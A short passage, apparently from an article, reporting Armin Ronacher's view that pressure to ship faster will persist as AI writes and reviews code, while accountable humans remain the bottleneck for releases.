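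Ronacher doesn't expect limits to solve the problem, because the pressure to go faster will continue. AI might write and review changes overnight, and people might approve them in the morning with little scrutiny. But a machine can't take responsibility for a bad release, so he thinks people will remain the bottleneck as long as they are accountable for what they ship.
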